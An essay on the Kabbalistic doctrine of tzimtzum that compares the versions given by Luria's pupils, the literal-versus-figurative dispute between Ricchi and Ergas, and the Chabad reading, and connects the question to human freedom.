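# Literal and figurative tzimtzum, and whether divine contraction leaves a free space

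## Luria's account of the contraction and the question it leaves

Tzimtzum, Hebrew for "contraction", is a teaching of Jewish mysticism about what God did before creating the world. Isaac Luria (1534–1572), who taught it in the Galilean town of Safed, reasoned that a God who fills everything leaves no place for a world. In his account, God therefore first contracted, leaving an empty space in which the world came to be. Luria's readers have disagreed ever since about whether God really withdrew from that space or is only hidden in it. In the eighteenth century their disagreement became part of the conflict in Lithuania between the Hasidim, a new pietist movement, and the Mitnagdim, the rabbis who opposed them. The disagreement also bears on human choice, because people seem to have room to act if God has withdrawn, but it is less clear that they do if God is only hidden.

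Luria inherited most of his vocabulary from earlier Kabbalah, the main tradition of Jewish mysticism, which took shape in Provence and Spain from the twelfth century on. Its central book, the Zohar, appeared in Spain late in the thirteenth century. Kabbalists call God as he is in himself Ein Sof ("without end") and hold that no description fits him. Human beings can speak only about the ten sefirot, the powers through which Ein Sof becomes manifest. The highest is "crown", the lowest is "kingdom", and those between them include wisdom, love and judgment. The sefirot emanate from Ein Sof without diminishing it, as one candle lights another.

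Kabbalists argued for three centuries over whether the sefirot were God himself or tools in God's hand. Moses Cordovero, the leading kabbalist in Safed until his death in 1570, answered that they are both, as a living creature is both soul and body. The argument matters here because later readers of Luria relied heavily on a related distinction between God's essence, by which they mean what God is apart from any manifestation, and the light of Ein Sof, by which they mean God's manifestation of himself. Theologians find a contraction of God's essence much harder to accept than a contraction of his light, because it would mean that God himself changed and not only that his light dimmed.

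### Why an infinite God would have to contract

If the light of Ein Sof fills everything, there is no place for anything else, and putting the world outside God would limit a God who has no limits. Gershom Scholem, the historian who founded the academic study of Kabbalah, asked in a German essay of 1970: "How can things arise which aren't God Himself?" Goldman, who translates the question in *Western Philosophy's Sources in the Lurian Kabbalah*, also sets out the dilemma Scholem saw behind it. If God did not create the world from nothing, it is hard to make sense of his intervening in its history. But if he did, nothing except God existed beforehand, so whatever he made must have come out of God, and the result is pantheism, the view that God and the world are one substance. Contraction is supposed to avoid both problems. God first brings about the nothing by going into himself, and then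 creates within it.

Louis Jacobs, a British rabbi and scholar whose translation and commentary appear in My Jewish Learning's *God's Withdrawal*, describes the difficulty more as an excess of light than a shortage of room. Wherever God is, his majesty would overpower any creature and swallow it up. Chabad, the Hasidic school that Shneur Zalman of Liadi founded, gives another version. According to Chabadpedia's *The First Tzimtzum*, an online encyclopedia entry that argues the school's side, an infinite God working through an ordinary chain of causes and effects would have produced only infinite worlds, so finite worlds need a break in the chain.

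If the problem is that God leaves no room for a world, he has to withdraw, but if the problem is that his light is too strong for a world to exist, he can conceal the light and stay where he is. So a good part of the later dispute is already present in how one states the problem.

In most Kabbalah before Luria, creation begins when Ein Sof starts to shine outward into the sefirot, and nothing has to move aside first. Neither the Zohar nor Cordovero seems to treat finding room for a world as a problem. The eighteenth-century rabbi Jacob Emden, quoted in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Tzimtzum*, therefore probably overstated how obvious tzimtzum is. He wrote that it needed no prophet or angel to reveal it, because human reason attests to it and no one can picture creation otherwise.

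The word "tzimtzum" is much older than Luria. In rabbinic legend God contracts his presence to dwell between the poles of the Ark in the sanctuary, so contraction there means concentration into a place, whereas for Luria it means removal from one. Barak Hoffman reviews historians' work on the idea's origins in his Hebrew study *The Lurianic Zimzum Revisited* (2021). Moshe Idel traced the idea through Spanish Kabbalah to Nachmanides in the thirteenth century, and Dalia Hoshen traced it further back, to the rabbis of the first centuries. Bracha Sack also found the word in Cordovero. Hoffman thinks the likeness there is mostly verbal, because Cordovero uses "place" in the divine world to mean what a mind can grasp of God, whereas Luria's pupils use "place" in its physical sense.

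Scholem changed his mind about why the idea of contraction arose when it did. In lectures of 1938, as Goldman recounts, he treated the Kabbalah of Safed as a response to the expulsion of the Jews from Spain in 1492. Twenty years later he saw the contraction as a bold solution to the problems of Neoplatonism, the late Greek philosophy in which everything flows in stages from the One. Idel's findings fit the later view better, because the idea was already developing in thirteenth-century Spain and so cannot have begun as a reaction to the expulsion. The expulsion might still help to explain why so many people adopted it.

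### A teaching known through pupils

Luria taught in Safed for only about two years before he died, and he wrote almost nothing besides a commentary on a short section of the Zohar and a few Sabbath hymns. Everything else comes from his pupils, whose accounts differ. Hoffman counts five different descriptions of the contraction among them.

The account that became standard is by Chaim Vital, Luria's chief disciple. His main book, *Etz Chaim* ("Tree of Life"), was meant to pass the teaching on to later generations, and he kept adding to it in Damascus until he died. Vital was on bad terms with his rival Joseph ibn Tabul, a North African who joined the circle in 1570 and kept teaching in Safed after Luria's death. Scholem records in *Joseph ibn Ṭabūl* that ibn Tabul's treatise was finally printed in Jerusalem in 1921, under Vital's name. Another pupil, Moses Jonah, may not have described a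 contraction at all. Israel Sarug presented himself as a disciple, though it is doubtful that he ever studied with Luria. His version greatly influenced later Kabbalah.

### Vital's version, step by step

The passage that nearly everyone quotes is in the second branch of the first gate of *Etz Chaim*. In Jacobs's translation on My Jewish Learning, Vital starts with a "simple higher light" that filled everything and left no vacuum. The light had no beginning or end and was the same throughout.

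Then the will to create arose in the light. Vital does not write that Ein Sof willed it, and Jacobs thinks this indirect wording is deliberate, because how Ein Sof wills is beyond human understanding. Vital says the purpose was for God to realise his acts, names and attributes, which presumably need someone or something to be exercised upon.

In the contraction that followed, Ein Sof concentrated himself at the point in the middle of the light and withdrew the light from there in every direction, leaving a vacated space (in Hebrew *chalal panui*) around the point. Vital argues that this space was round because the light had been perfectly even, so it could not have withdrawn further on one side than on another. He adds that mathematicians know that no figure is more equal than the circle. If the space had been a square or a triangle, its corners would have left the light nearer to the centre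 in some directions than in others.

The argument is odd because an infinite light has no middle to withdraw from. Jacobs makes this point, and sees the great difficulty in the idea of limiting the limitless. The argument is also oddly geometrical for what is supposed to be a figure of speech. Hoffman suspects that the circle comes from the nested heavenly spheres of Aristotle's astronomy.

As Hoffman stresses, Vital's space in *Etz Chaim* is wholly empty of light until the next step, and Vital does not use the word "residue" (*reshimu*) when he describes the contraction there. Many later retellings put a residue, a trace of light that stayed behind, inside Vital's circle, but it comes from ibn Tabul's account. Vital calls the emptiness "empty air", but in earlier Kabbalah "air" could stand for the first thing to emanate from God, or occasionally for the emanating God himself. Hoffman leaves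 open what Vital meant by it.

Ein Sof then extends a single straight line, the ray (*kav*), from the surrounding light down into the empty space. Vital compares the ray to a thin pipe that carries the waters of the upper light to the worlds. In Sefaria's Hebrew text of the chapter on the circular sefirot, he adds that the light spreads slowly rather than running straight to the bottom. At the start of its descent it widens into a wheel, the first of a series of circles nested inside the space.

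In Vital's account, the first circle must not cling to the light around the space, because it would dissolve into that light, its own power would no longer show, and everything would be Ein Sof alone as before. Only the ray joins the two. In the shorter version that Chabadpedia translates from *Otzrot Chaim*, another of Vital's books, the ray stops short of the far side for the same reason. If it reached across, the light within would reunite with the light outside. So a little of the original emptiness remains as a gap between the light inside and the light around it, and the separateness of the world depends on that gap.

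Everything else happens inside the space. The light of the ray first forms ten concentric circles, one for each of the sefirot, and then a line in the shape of a human figure, which the kabbalists call Primordial Man. Below it are the four worlds of emanation, creation, formation and making. The last is the physical universe or, by some accounts, its spiritual counterpart.

The light is held in vessels, which in Vital's account seem to consist of light that thickened as it moved down and drew back again. Hoffman concedes that it is unclear how this process relates to the contraction, and wonders whether Luria himself left it unclear. The vessels of the three highest sefirot held, but those of the next six received their light all at once and broke one after another, and the vessel of the last cracked. Some of the light returned to its source. The rest fell with the shards, which gave rise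 to the "husks" (the powers of evil) and to coarse matter. Nothing in the world is now where God meant it to be, and the work of human beings is to free the fallen light and repair the damage through the commandments and prayer.

The contents of the space therefore change at each step. After the withdrawal, it holds nothing. After the ray enters, it holds light that has come straight from Ein Sof, and soon also vessels, which are the same light in a denser state. After the vessels break, it holds the wreckage of both. From the ray's entry onward, everything in the space comes from God.

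The space is empty for one step of the story. But Jacobs points out that the kabbalists use "before" and "after" loosely here, since they think of the whole process as outside time, and of time itself as created. If that is right, there was never a time when the space was empty. The empty space is a stage in an explanation, a condition for there being a world. The ray is just as much a part of that explanation because, as Jacobs explains, nothing can exist without God's power, so something of Ein Sof has to be in the space for it to contain anything.

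### Ibn Tabul: the contraction as a separating out of judgment

In ibn Tabul's version, the light before creation is not quite simple, because the power of judgment (*din*) is mixed into it. In Kabbalah, judgment is whatever limits, measures and holds back, while love or mercy gives without measure. No finite thing could exist without judgment, but when it becomes excessive it is the root of evil. Ibn Tabul argues that judgment must have been in Ein Sof from the start, because everything below needs a root above, and Ein Sof would lack something if judgment had no root there. Hoffman reports him as saying that it went unnoticed, like a grain of dust that does not cloud a great sea.

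When God wished to create, he gathered these scattered roots of judgment together. In Ibn Tabul's *Derush Hefsi Bah*, as Elliot Wolfson translates it, the judgment "coalesces in one place", and this causes the light to withdraw. A residue of light stays behind, mixed with the judgment, and because it is only a vestige, it counts as belonging to judgment as well. Ibn Tabul compares the residue to the sun's glow as distinct from the sun itself, and elsewhere calls it a "dark light". His contraction therefore reduces a great light to a small one and never reaches total darkness.

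He illustrates this with a biblical picture, Hoffman explains. In Genesis the waters draw back and dry land appears. The waters are the light of Ein Sof, and the land is the power of judgment that they had covered. God also makes a shore so that the sea will not flood back, and leaves a hole in it the size of a needle's point. A single point of light comes through the hole in the shape of the letter yod, the smallest in the Hebrew alphabet. Nothing could be created if the light came in at its old strength.

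The yod brings in a "measuring line", which ibn Tabul likens to a hammer shaping a raw lump. The line separates the residue of light from the judgment, makes the judgment into a vessel and puts the light inside, as a soul goes into a body. Vital's ray is passive by comparison, serving only as a pipe. Ibn Tabul mentions a large part of the space with no trace of light only once the residue has moved into its vessel. This emptiness does not last either, because the light breaks out of the first vessel, fills the whole space and goes back up. It leaves a second residue, from which a second, dimmer vessel forms.

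Both pupils describe an empty space, but at different points in the story. Vital's space is empty before it receives light, while ibn Tabul's contains light at the outset and becomes partly empty later, through tidying up. Ibn Tabul also says that a vessel is a vessel only relative to the finer light inside it, and that seen from the level below it is simply light. This makes the word "empty" harder to use with confidence, because if it holds at every level, all the material in the space is light of some grade.

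The bigger difference is over what the contraction was for. In *Etz Chaim* it makes room. For ibn Tabul it also brings out of God something that had been dissolved in him, and some scholars describe it as a cleansing of Ein Sof. Isaiah Tishby, who in 1942 became the first to compare the two versions, thought they differed mainly over whether the root of evil lies in Ein Sof itself. He believed that ibn Tabul had kept Luria's view and that Vital knew it but hid it because it was too dangerous. His evidence was another of Vital's books, *Mevo She'arim*, where Vital writes that every contraction is judgment and that the root of judgment began to show when God made the space. Vital immediately adds that no one should imagine judgment was openly present there.

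Hoffman recounts other readings of the same evidence. Ronit Meroz argues that Luria first taught that Ein Sof contains evil and needs cleansing, then towards the end of his life taught that it is wholly one, and that Vital faithfully recorded both stages. Yosef Avivi holds that Luria taught two complementary accounts, one of the inner side of the worlds and one of the outer, and that both appear in the writings of both pupils. Hoffman rejects these solutions. In his English abstract, he concludes that ibn Tabul "did not stay faithful to the Ari's [Luria's] teachings" and developed his own version. He also finds no essential difference between *Mevo She'arim* and *Etz Chaim*, which removes Tishby's strongest evidence.

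Each of these positions is an inference from pupils' notes on lectures that Luria never wrote down, so the question is not settled. Someone who argues from the residue that God never quite left the space is therefore relying on ibn Tabul, and cannot simply cite Luria for it.

### Sarug's folded garment

Israel Sarug's version puts several stages before the contraction. Ein Sof at first took delight in its self-sufficiency. This delight caused a kind of shaking, which stirred up the root of judgment and left a pattern of points engraved in Ein Sof. From these points came a "garment" woven from 231 combinations of Hebrew letters, which Sarug regards as the Torah in its first form, a plan of everything that would ever exist. The garment was twice as large as the worlds would need, so it folded in two, and this fold is the contraction. One half now lies behind the other, and the lifted half has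 left a space, which in this version is square.

Sarug is clear that this space is not a vacuum, although the garment is missing from it. A residue of light remains there, along with some of the light of Ein Sof, which acts as a soul to everything in the space. Without that soul, everything there would return to Ein Sof. This version leaves more of God in the space than any other early version, and it came with repeated reminders that the language is symbolic.

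Sarug's account, however, is weak evidence for what Luria taught. Scholem argued in 1940 that Sarug never studied with Luria, since neither Vital nor other writings from Safed in those years mention him. Meroz replied that Sarug could have come and gone before Vital arrived. Hoffman sides with Scholem, noting that Sarug wrote a commentary on a section of the Zohar that Luria had already explained in writing, yet shows no sign of knowing Luria's commentary. If Sarug had been there before Vital, he would probably have known of it, because Luria recommended it to a pupil in a letter from that period.

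### Did they mean it?

Vital's text leaves unclear whether he is describing an event or using an image. Jacobs is firm that it is an image. He writes on My Jewish Learning that the kabbalists "never tire of warning their readers" against thinking there is really a space in God, and that missing this makes the subject incredibly crude. God is outside space, so "above", "below" and "line" can only be figurative.

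That is a fair account of how most kabbalists came to teach the doctrine, but it is more doubtful for Luria's own circle. Several scholars Hoffman cites, including Rachel Elior and Yehuda Liebes, hold that Luria's Kabbalah describes the upper worlds as they actually are, not through symbols and allegories. Others go further and say that it was meant as a science, especially in Vital's hands. Vital's proof about the circle fits their view, since people do not usually defend a metaphor with mathematics. But "literal" need not mean "spatial". One can believe that God truly withdrew without believing that he moved some distance to the side, and Vital could well have thought his geometry was exact and its subject bodiless.

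The early texts also leave unsettled what contracted. The earliest sources for the doctrine do not separate the essence of Ein Sof from its light, and the contraction seems to happen in both. Later readers separated them when they tried to reconcile the doctrine with the belief that God does not change, since the essence is untouched if only the light contracted. Chabadpedia distinguishes four possible positions, based on whether the contraction is literal and whether it happened in the light alone or in its source as well. People who seem to be on opposite sides sometimes disagree on only one of these questions.

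Philosophically minded readers soon took up Luria's account. In *Conceptualizations of tzimtzum in Baroque Italian Kabbalah*, Idel studies three who were active in Italy around 1600: Menahem Azariah of Fano, Joseph Solomon of Candia and Abraham Herrera. Each brought philosophical concepts to what Idel calls Luria's "mythopoeic" (myth-making) thinking. Menahem Azariah, for example, came to represent the view that the contraction took place only in God's will. By the 1730s there were two declared parties, with Immanuel Chai Ricchi defending the literal reading and Joseph Ergas the figurative one.

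In *Tzimtzum (Contraction/Concealment)*, Drob distinguishes two senses of the Hebrew word, one concerning being (withdrawal, condensation) and the other concerning knowledge (concealment). An example from arithmetic illustrates the second. An unlimited mind sees at once that 21/3, 126/18 and 6.72 + 0.28 are all the number 7, and only a limited mind takes them for different things. On this view, creation takes nothing away from God but limits what is known of him. Drob says that Luria's theory needs both senses, but also that a physical contraction is impossible, because there was no space until the contraction produced it. The arithmetic example shows well how many things could really be one. It helps less to explain whose knowledge is limited, since in Luria's account the limited minds do not exist until after the contraction.

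On the literal reading (*tzimtzum kipshuto*), God really withdrew from the vacated space. On the concealment reading (*tzimtzum shelo kipshuto*), God is as fully present there as before and is only hidden from the creatures who live in it.

In Vital's narrative, the creatures depend on God even though they live in a space from which he has withdrawn. They consist of his light and receive their life through a pipe that he let down. This makes it less simple to say that the literal reading gives them freedom. Scholem, in the 1970 essay that Goldman translates, adds that the withdrawal cannot have been a single event in the past. God has to keep contracting at every stage to maintain his absence, for if he stopped there would at once be nothing but God. The concealment reading seems to leave the creatures less freedom for a different reason. If God still fills the space, there may be no one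 besides God in it to be free.

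## The literal reading: God absent, providence present

Immanuel Chai Ricchi (1688–1743) made the best-known case for the literal reading in *Yosher Levav*, a Hebrew book published in Amsterdam in 1737. He held that God left the space but that his providence, meaning his knowledge and direction of what happens, still reaches every part of it. Ricchi was replying to *Shomer Emunim* by Joseph Ergas, who had died in 1730. That book, published in Amsterdam in 1736, took the opposite view.

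In *Bridging the Kabbalistic Gap*, a review of a modern book on the dispute, Naor (2016) writes that this exchange brought the Hebrew names for the two readings into general use. The question had already come up in the previous century, when Meir Poppers wrote in notes on Vital's *Etz Chaim* that Vital and ibn Tabul seemed to him to have understood from Luria that the contraction was literal. Naor reports that the scholar Menachem Kallus considers this the earliest discussion of the matter.

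Ricchi knew Luria's system well. He went to Safed in 1718 to study it and stayed for two years. In 1727 he published *Mishnat Chasidim*, a digest of Luria's Kabbalah that became popular, even among people who rejected his view of the contraction.

### God's honour and the king at the window

Ricchi thought that reason could not settle the question. Jewish Virtual Library's *Ricchi, Raphael Immanuel ben Abraham Ḥai* explains that he found it impossible to understand either how worlds could arise unless God, who fills everything, made room for them, or how God could withdraw into himself. According to Chabadpedia, he also granted that an all-powerful God could have created a world without contracting. People know of the contraction only from the teaching Luria handed down, so they cannot work out by reasoning how God did it.

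Concern for God's honour decided the matter for Ricchi. If the contraction is only a figure of speech, then God's essence is present in everything, including base and disgusting things. Ricchi thought this degraded God, and so anyone who cares for God's honour should take the contraction literally. He compared God to a king who looks through his window at something filthy. The king can see the filth, and presumably have someone deal with it, without being in it himself.

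Ricchi also applies this picture to the text most awkward for a literalist, the statement in the *Tikkunei Zohar*, a later part of the Zohar literature, that no place is empty of God. He takes it to mean that no place is empty of God's providence. This reading is strained, since the sentence is about God and not his supervision. But anyone who believes in a vacated space has to qualify the sentence somehow. Those who take the contraction figuratively can accept it as written, but they have to qualify Luria's account instead.

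Ricchi wrote that he accepted the literal sense because it sat better with his heart, not because of any philosophical inquiry into God's being, so it would be unfair to fault him for not proving it. But the argument has a weakness even as an appeal to the heart. A king keeps out of filth because filth can soil him. If nothing can soil God, he loses nothing by being present in a low place, and a pious person might feel, as many Hasidim did, that finding him even there honours him more.

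### Chapter 15: a withdrawal that creatures cannot detect

Ricchi begins chapter 15 of *Yosher Levav* by allowing that, although the contraction itself was literal, in a sense the way God carried it out was not. Avinoam Fraenkel, a modern translator of both Ergas and Chaim of Volozhin, sets out the reasoning in *Rabbi Chaim Volozhin’s Motivation to Write Nefesh HaChaim*, an essay that replies to Naor's review. On his account, the argument begins after the contraction, when a residue of light remains in the space. This residue has more creative power than people can imagine, so they cannot distinguish it from Ein Sof. Relative to them, it is as if God had never contracted, but relative to Ein Sof the contraction is literal, because the residue is like a physical object by comparison.

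Someone who can count only to a hundred cannot tell a million from infinity and might treat them as the same, even though the gap between them is infinite. Similarly, in chapter 15, which reverses the concealment reading, God's essence has gone, but what he left behind is so great that creatures might as well be in his full presence.

Ricchi could have taken the residue from Israel Sarug, whose tradition he used alongside Vital's. The residue lets him partly explain how a world could survive without God in it, since a trace of God's light is there even though his essence is not.

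Fraenkel and Naor disagree about what the chapter commits Ricchi to. Fraenkel argues in general that the apparent literalists were describing how things look to creatures, and so did not really contradict those who held that nothing had changed for God. Naor objects that this reverses Ricchi's position, because Ricchi writes that the contraction is literal relative to Ein Sof and only "as if" absent relative to us. Fraenkel replies that the passage concerns only the residue. He takes Ricchi's general position from chapter 13, where Ricchi admits that he cannot imagine how God could contract when no space was empty of him, and blames his own lack of knowledge. Fraenkel concludes that Ricchi regarded God's own perspective as unknowable and was describing a removal that appears to creatures.

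Naor seems to be right about this. Someone who admits that he cannot understand how an event happened has not said that it only appeared to happen. Fraenkel's explanation of the residue, the clearest account of the chapter, also makes Ricchi more of a literalist, because it describes a contraction that is real for God but that creatures could not notice.

### Ergas's objections

Ergas was a rabbi in Livorno, where Ricchi also lived for a time. According to Kavvanah's *Rabbi Joseph Ergas- Shomer Emunim* (2022), a blog post that includes an interview with Fraenkel, Ergas first became famous for pamphlets against Nehemiah Hayyun. Hayyun had used Luria's Kabbalah to support the theology of the Sabbatians, who still believed in the failed messiah Sabbatai Zevi, so Ergas had a practical reason to care how people read Luria. He wrote *Shomer Emunim* as two dialogues between Shealtiel, a sceptical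 Talmudist, and Yehoyada, a kabbalist who speaks for Ergas. The figurative reading that Yehoyada defends goes back to Abraham Herrera.

Yehoyada claims that anyone who takes the contraction literally contradicts most of the principles of the faith. He gives several arguments, and Ricchi answers some better than others.

Ergas argues that only bodies can contract, ascend or descend, and that God has no body. He relies on Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher whose third principle of faith is that God is incorporeal. He quotes a later rabbi's statement of that principle, according to which God is not subject to anything that affects a body, such as "movement, standing or other [bodily] changes". Scriptural Mormonism's *Excerpts from Rabbi Yosef Ergas, Shomer Emunim* (2024) reproduces the statement from Fraenkel's translation. The same objection applies to place, because a thing can withdraw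 only from a place where it was located. The early rabbis had said that God is the place of the world and that the world is not his place.

Ricchi has no direct answer to this, only his general one that the intellect cannot judge how God contracted. He could fairly say that he never claimed God moved from one spot to another, and that "withdrew" is the least bad word for a real change that nobody can picture. But his comparison with the king does not help him, since a king at a window is in a different place from the filth. Tzadok Hakohen Rabinowitz, a Hasidic master in nineteenth-century Lublin whom Naor quotes, thought that Ricchi had slipped into a wholly bodily conception of God, but still called him "a great and holy man". Rabinowitz judged the error less serious than it might have been, citing a medieval critic who had objected when Maimonides classed believers in a bodily God as heretics.

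The objection also damages Ricchi's own main argument. If God is not subject to what affects bodies, dirty surroundings cannot affect him, and he has no need to leave to protect his honour.

One objection to the literal reading is that a vacated circle with a line running into it would give Ein Sof a shape and an edge. Ergas supports this objection with Luria's writings, which state that Ein Sof has no form and that people speak of forms above the ten sefirot only so that human beings can relate to them. They say the same about the head, ears and eyes of Primordial Man, who is only an emanation. They also forbid discussion of his inner essence, allowing discussion only of the light that comes out of him. Ergas reasons that if this is true of an emanation, it must be all the more true of its source. The circle and the line therefore describe how Ein Sof gives to others, not its essence.

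This is Ergas's best evidence about what Luria meant, and it makes a literal circle hard to defend. It is less effective against a literal withdrawal, because a reader can give up the circle, the line and every other shape and still believe that God was once fully present where he now is not. Ricchi drew the opposite conclusion from *Etz Chaim*. Ergas's wording also leaves room for a real contraction, because if the imagery is about what Ein Sof gives to others, that might have contracted while its essence did not.

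In his argument about limit, Ricchi distinguishes between a limit that comes from a thing's own nature and one that the thing imposes on itself. The first kind is a defect, because the thing cannot be otherwise. God's contraction is of the second kind, since he willed it and can cancel it at any moment. In the same way, a strong man who chooses to lift only one finger is no weaker for it. This is a good answer to the charge that contraction makes God less powerful, but it does not answer the charge that Ein Sof cannot have any edge, even one that God chose.

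Ergas held that God does not change, and that even creating many creatures leaves him exactly as he was. If God was present in a region and then left it, he changed. This is the hardest objection for Ricchi. His point about the will does not answer it, because a God who cancelled the contraction would be changing a second time. He could have replied that the whole process lies outside time, but then it is hard to say what is literal about the withdrawal, since God never withdrew at any point in time.

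Ergas rejects a literal contraction even on the view, associated with Menahem Azariah of Fano, that it took place only in God's will. He argues that a description names a thing's essence, a part of it, or a quality it has. Only God knows his essence or any part of it. Qualities such as wisdom are additions to whatever has them, and Ein Sof has nothing added to it. Ergas applies this even to "intellectual will". If he is right, Ricchi cannot defend a limit by saying that God willed it, at least if he means a will distinct from God's essence.

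But this argument threatens much more than Ricchi's position. Luria's story begins when the will to create arises, so if no one may speak of will in Ein Sof, the beginning of the story becomes a figure of speech along with everything after it. Ergas would probably accept that, but he would then have to explain what the figure stands for. Chabadpedia, which takes his side in the dispute, concedes that he never fully explains what the contraction is. In the recent lecture *God and the World*, Abraham makes this complaint about the figurative reading in general, calling it a metaphor with no addressee and no referent. If God did nothing that resembles contracting, it is not obvious what the metaphor describes.

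Ergas makes the stronger philosophical case. He shows that a literal contraction conflicts with what nearly all Jewish thinkers since Maimonides had believed about God. When asked whether contraction implies that God has a body or changes, Ricchi can only reply that reason has no authority there. That reply is consistent, but if human beings cannot judge what is possible for God, it is not clear why they should trust their judgement about what is beneath his honour.

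### Emden and the pump

Jacob Emden, the rabbi who thought that unaided reason could discover the contraction, was a surprising ally for Ricchi because he took the contraction literally despite being willing to doubt a sacred text. His remarks on the contraction are in *Mitpachat Sefarim* (Altona, 1768), which Morsel-Eisenberg (2022), in *Mysticism, Rationalism, and Criticism*, describes as a critique that casts doubt on the Zohar's origin and authorship.

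Naor reports that Emden compared the contraction to the vacuum made by a pump. Experimenters had been pumping air out of closed vessels since the mid-seventeenth century, showing that a nearly empty space could exist, which many followers of Aristotle had denied. The comparison partly suits Vital's account, since air rushes back into the vessel as soon as the seal breaks, much as Vital's light would flood the space if nothing kept it out. But a pump moves air out of the vessel, and nothing is outside Ein Sof. The comparison therefore makes an empty space easier to imagine but does not explain where an infinite God could go.

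Emden nevertheless criticised Ricchi sharply for arguing the point at all. He thought that the contraction was "certainly, absolutely" literal, that every believer had to assume this from the start, and that only heretics who denied that God created the world could think otherwise. The two men agreed that the contraction was literal, but Ricchi relied on tradition to establish this and Emden on reason.

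Emden's support does show that the literal reading was not a Sabbatian idea. He spent much of his life hunting down secret Sabbatians and would hardly have adopted a doctrine he associated with them.

### Elyashiv's later defence

Shlomo Elyashiv (1841–1926), a Lithuanian kabbalist in the tradition of the Vilna Gaon, is often called "the Leshem" after his four-part work *Leshem Shevo v-Achloma*. He wrote in his commentary on *Etz Chaim*, and in letters to the kabbalist Naftali Herz Halevi, that he took the contraction literally, as *Yosher Levav* describes it.

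Elyashiv's reasons came from his view of what Kabbalah is about. He wrote that its main importance concerns what is above, not what is below, and he objected to people who turned Luria's words into products of the imagination, as he thought some overeager readers of Moshe Chaim Luzzatto did. Rosenfeld (2016), in *A Tribute to Rav Shlomo Elyashiv, Author of Leshem Shevo v-Achloma*, reads this as a protest against reducing Luria's system to a story about history or the human mind, although Elyashiv did not deny that the system could teach about both.

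Elyashiv was also better equipped than Ricchi to answer Ergas. He placed every contraction in "kingdom" (*malchut*), the lowest of the ten sefirot, which for him has a counterpart at every level, including that of Ein Sof. As Fraenkel explains it, a change in the kingdom of a given level does not affect the level itself, so God's essence stays as it was. Elyashiv also drew on Azriel of Gerona, a thirteenth-century kabbalist who spoke of a power of limitation within the unlimited. On this view, a God who could act only without limit would lack an ability, so when he limits himself he exercises a power he always had. Ricchi had said something similar about God's will, but Azriel's idea makes the capacity for limits part of being unlimited.

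Fraenkel takes the confinement to kingdom as proof that Elyashiv was not really a literalist. That does not follow, because someone can hold that God withdrew only at his lowest level and still mean literally that he withdrew. Rosenfeld, more cautiously, thinks Elyashiv understood the contraction as a literal event, but in a complex way that makes it figurative as well, and finds it too simple to classify Elyashiv as either a literalist or a figurative reader.

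Meir Triebitz, a rabbi who teaches Elyashiv's works in Jerusalem, takes a stronger, opposing view. According to Rosenfeld, he argues that Elyashiv cleared Kabbalah of both pantheism and acosmism, the view that only God truly exists. Triebitz cites Elyashiv's literalism and use of Maimonides as support.

Much depends in practice on whether the world is real, because the commandments require people to do particular things at particular times and places. In his interview with Kavvanah, Fraenkel argues that if the physical world were an illusion, the Torah's instructions for living in it could seem meaningless. He draws heavily on Elyashiv, and the argument fits Triebitz's account of Elyashiv. It is a strong reason to reject acosmism, since it is hard to see how an unreal person could fulfil a duty. It is a much weaker reason to believe that God withdrew, because it supports the literal reading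 only if a world that God still fills would have to be an illusion. Fraenkel himself holds that the world is real and that God's essence nevertheless pervades it, though he admits that this looks paradoxical.

### Apart from God, but under supervision

On Ricchi's account, creatures exist in a place where God's essence is absent. If a person there throws a stone at someone, neither the person nor the stone is God, so God is not the one throwing it. This is the main attraction of the literal reading for anyone who cares about human choice, because it means there is someone other than God to whom those choices could belong.

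On the literal reading, creatures are still not independent of God. If God can cancel the contraction at any moment, as Ricchi insists, they have their place only as long as he chooses to leave it to them. God has withdrawn his presence from the space, but he still has knowledge of it and power over it, and his providence covers everything creatures do there.

How much freedom this leaves depends on whether the king at his window only watches or also directs what happens. If he only watches, the people below may decide a good deal for themselves, but if he also directs whatever happens, his being in the palace makes little difference to them. Ricchi's comparison is compatible with either, and his argument from honour gives no reason to prefer one, since governing filth from a distance is no more degrading than looking at it. Shneur Zalman of Liadi objected to the position on other grounds,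 denying that a God who had left the world could know it.

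## The Chabad reading: God hidden but not removed

The view that God hid himself in the contraction without leaving goes back to Abraham Cohen de Herrera, born in 1570 to Spanish Jews who lived outwardly as Christians. He learned Luria's Kabbalah from Israel Sarug in Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) and combined it with Neoplatonism in *Puerta del Cielo* ("Gate of Heaven"), which he wrote in Spanish.

Herrera starts from the idea that God depends on nothing, which for him also means that no condition binds God. So no category can contain God, not even that of creator, and Herrera thought that Luria's contraction referred to this remoteness. But no category can shut God out either, because a God who had to keep away from material things would be bound by a condition. Herrera concludes that the more complete a cause is, the further it rises above its effects and the further it extends into them. God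 is beyond all creatures and also fills them, and they are nothing apart from what they receive from him.

Ricchi could have accepted most of this. A king can have a key to every house without being in every house, and Ricchi's God chooses to stay out of low places. Herrera's argument depends on his last claim, that creatures are nothing apart from what they receive. If a creature's whole being flows into it from God, it is hard to see how God could be absent while the creature exists. But someone who thinks a cause can leave its effect behind, as a carpenter finishes a table and goes home, has no reason to accept Herrera's claim. Shneur Zalman of Liadi (1745–1812), the founder of Chabad, tried to show why God is not like the carpenter.

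### Creation at every moment

Shneur Zalman published his main book, the *Tanya*, in the winter of 1796–97. Tworek writes in *Rethinking Chabad Historiography* that it was meant to stand in for the personal guidance that a rebbe, a Hasidic leader, gave his followers. Its second part, the Gate of Unity and Faith, is about how God relates to the world.

In Genesis, God creates by speaking. Shneur Zalman, following the Baal Shem Tov, holds that God has never stopped saying those words, and that their letters are present in each thing and keep it in existence. Since Genesis does not name most things, he has to explain how the words reach them. In the Hebrew text in Sefaria's *Seven Teachings of the Baal Shem Tov #3*, the letters descend by exchanges and substitutions through 231 "gates", which is also the number of letter combinations woven into the garment in Sarug's account. Each step reduces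 the life in the letters until a single creature can receive it, and the creature's Hebrew name is the vessel for that life. So for Shneur Zalman, contraction also happens continuously, in the creation of each thing, including every stone.

Shneur Zalman argues for continuous creation by comparing it with the splitting of the Red Sea. A stone wall stands by itself, but water does not, so a wind had to keep blowing to hold the water upright. That water already existed and only had to behave differently. Bringing something out of nothing, he reasons, is a much greater departure from nature, so it needs its maker's constant action even more. If that action stopped, the thing would return to nothing.

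The weak point is the assumption that things do not continue to exist by themselves. Perhaps existence is like the stone wall, which needs a builder once and then stands without one. Shneur Zalman would presumably answer that the wall stands because of the nature of stone, whereas a thing that came from nothing has no earlier nature to keep it in existence. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on a particular view of existence, which the story of the sea illustrates but does not prove.

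### Sunlight inside the sun

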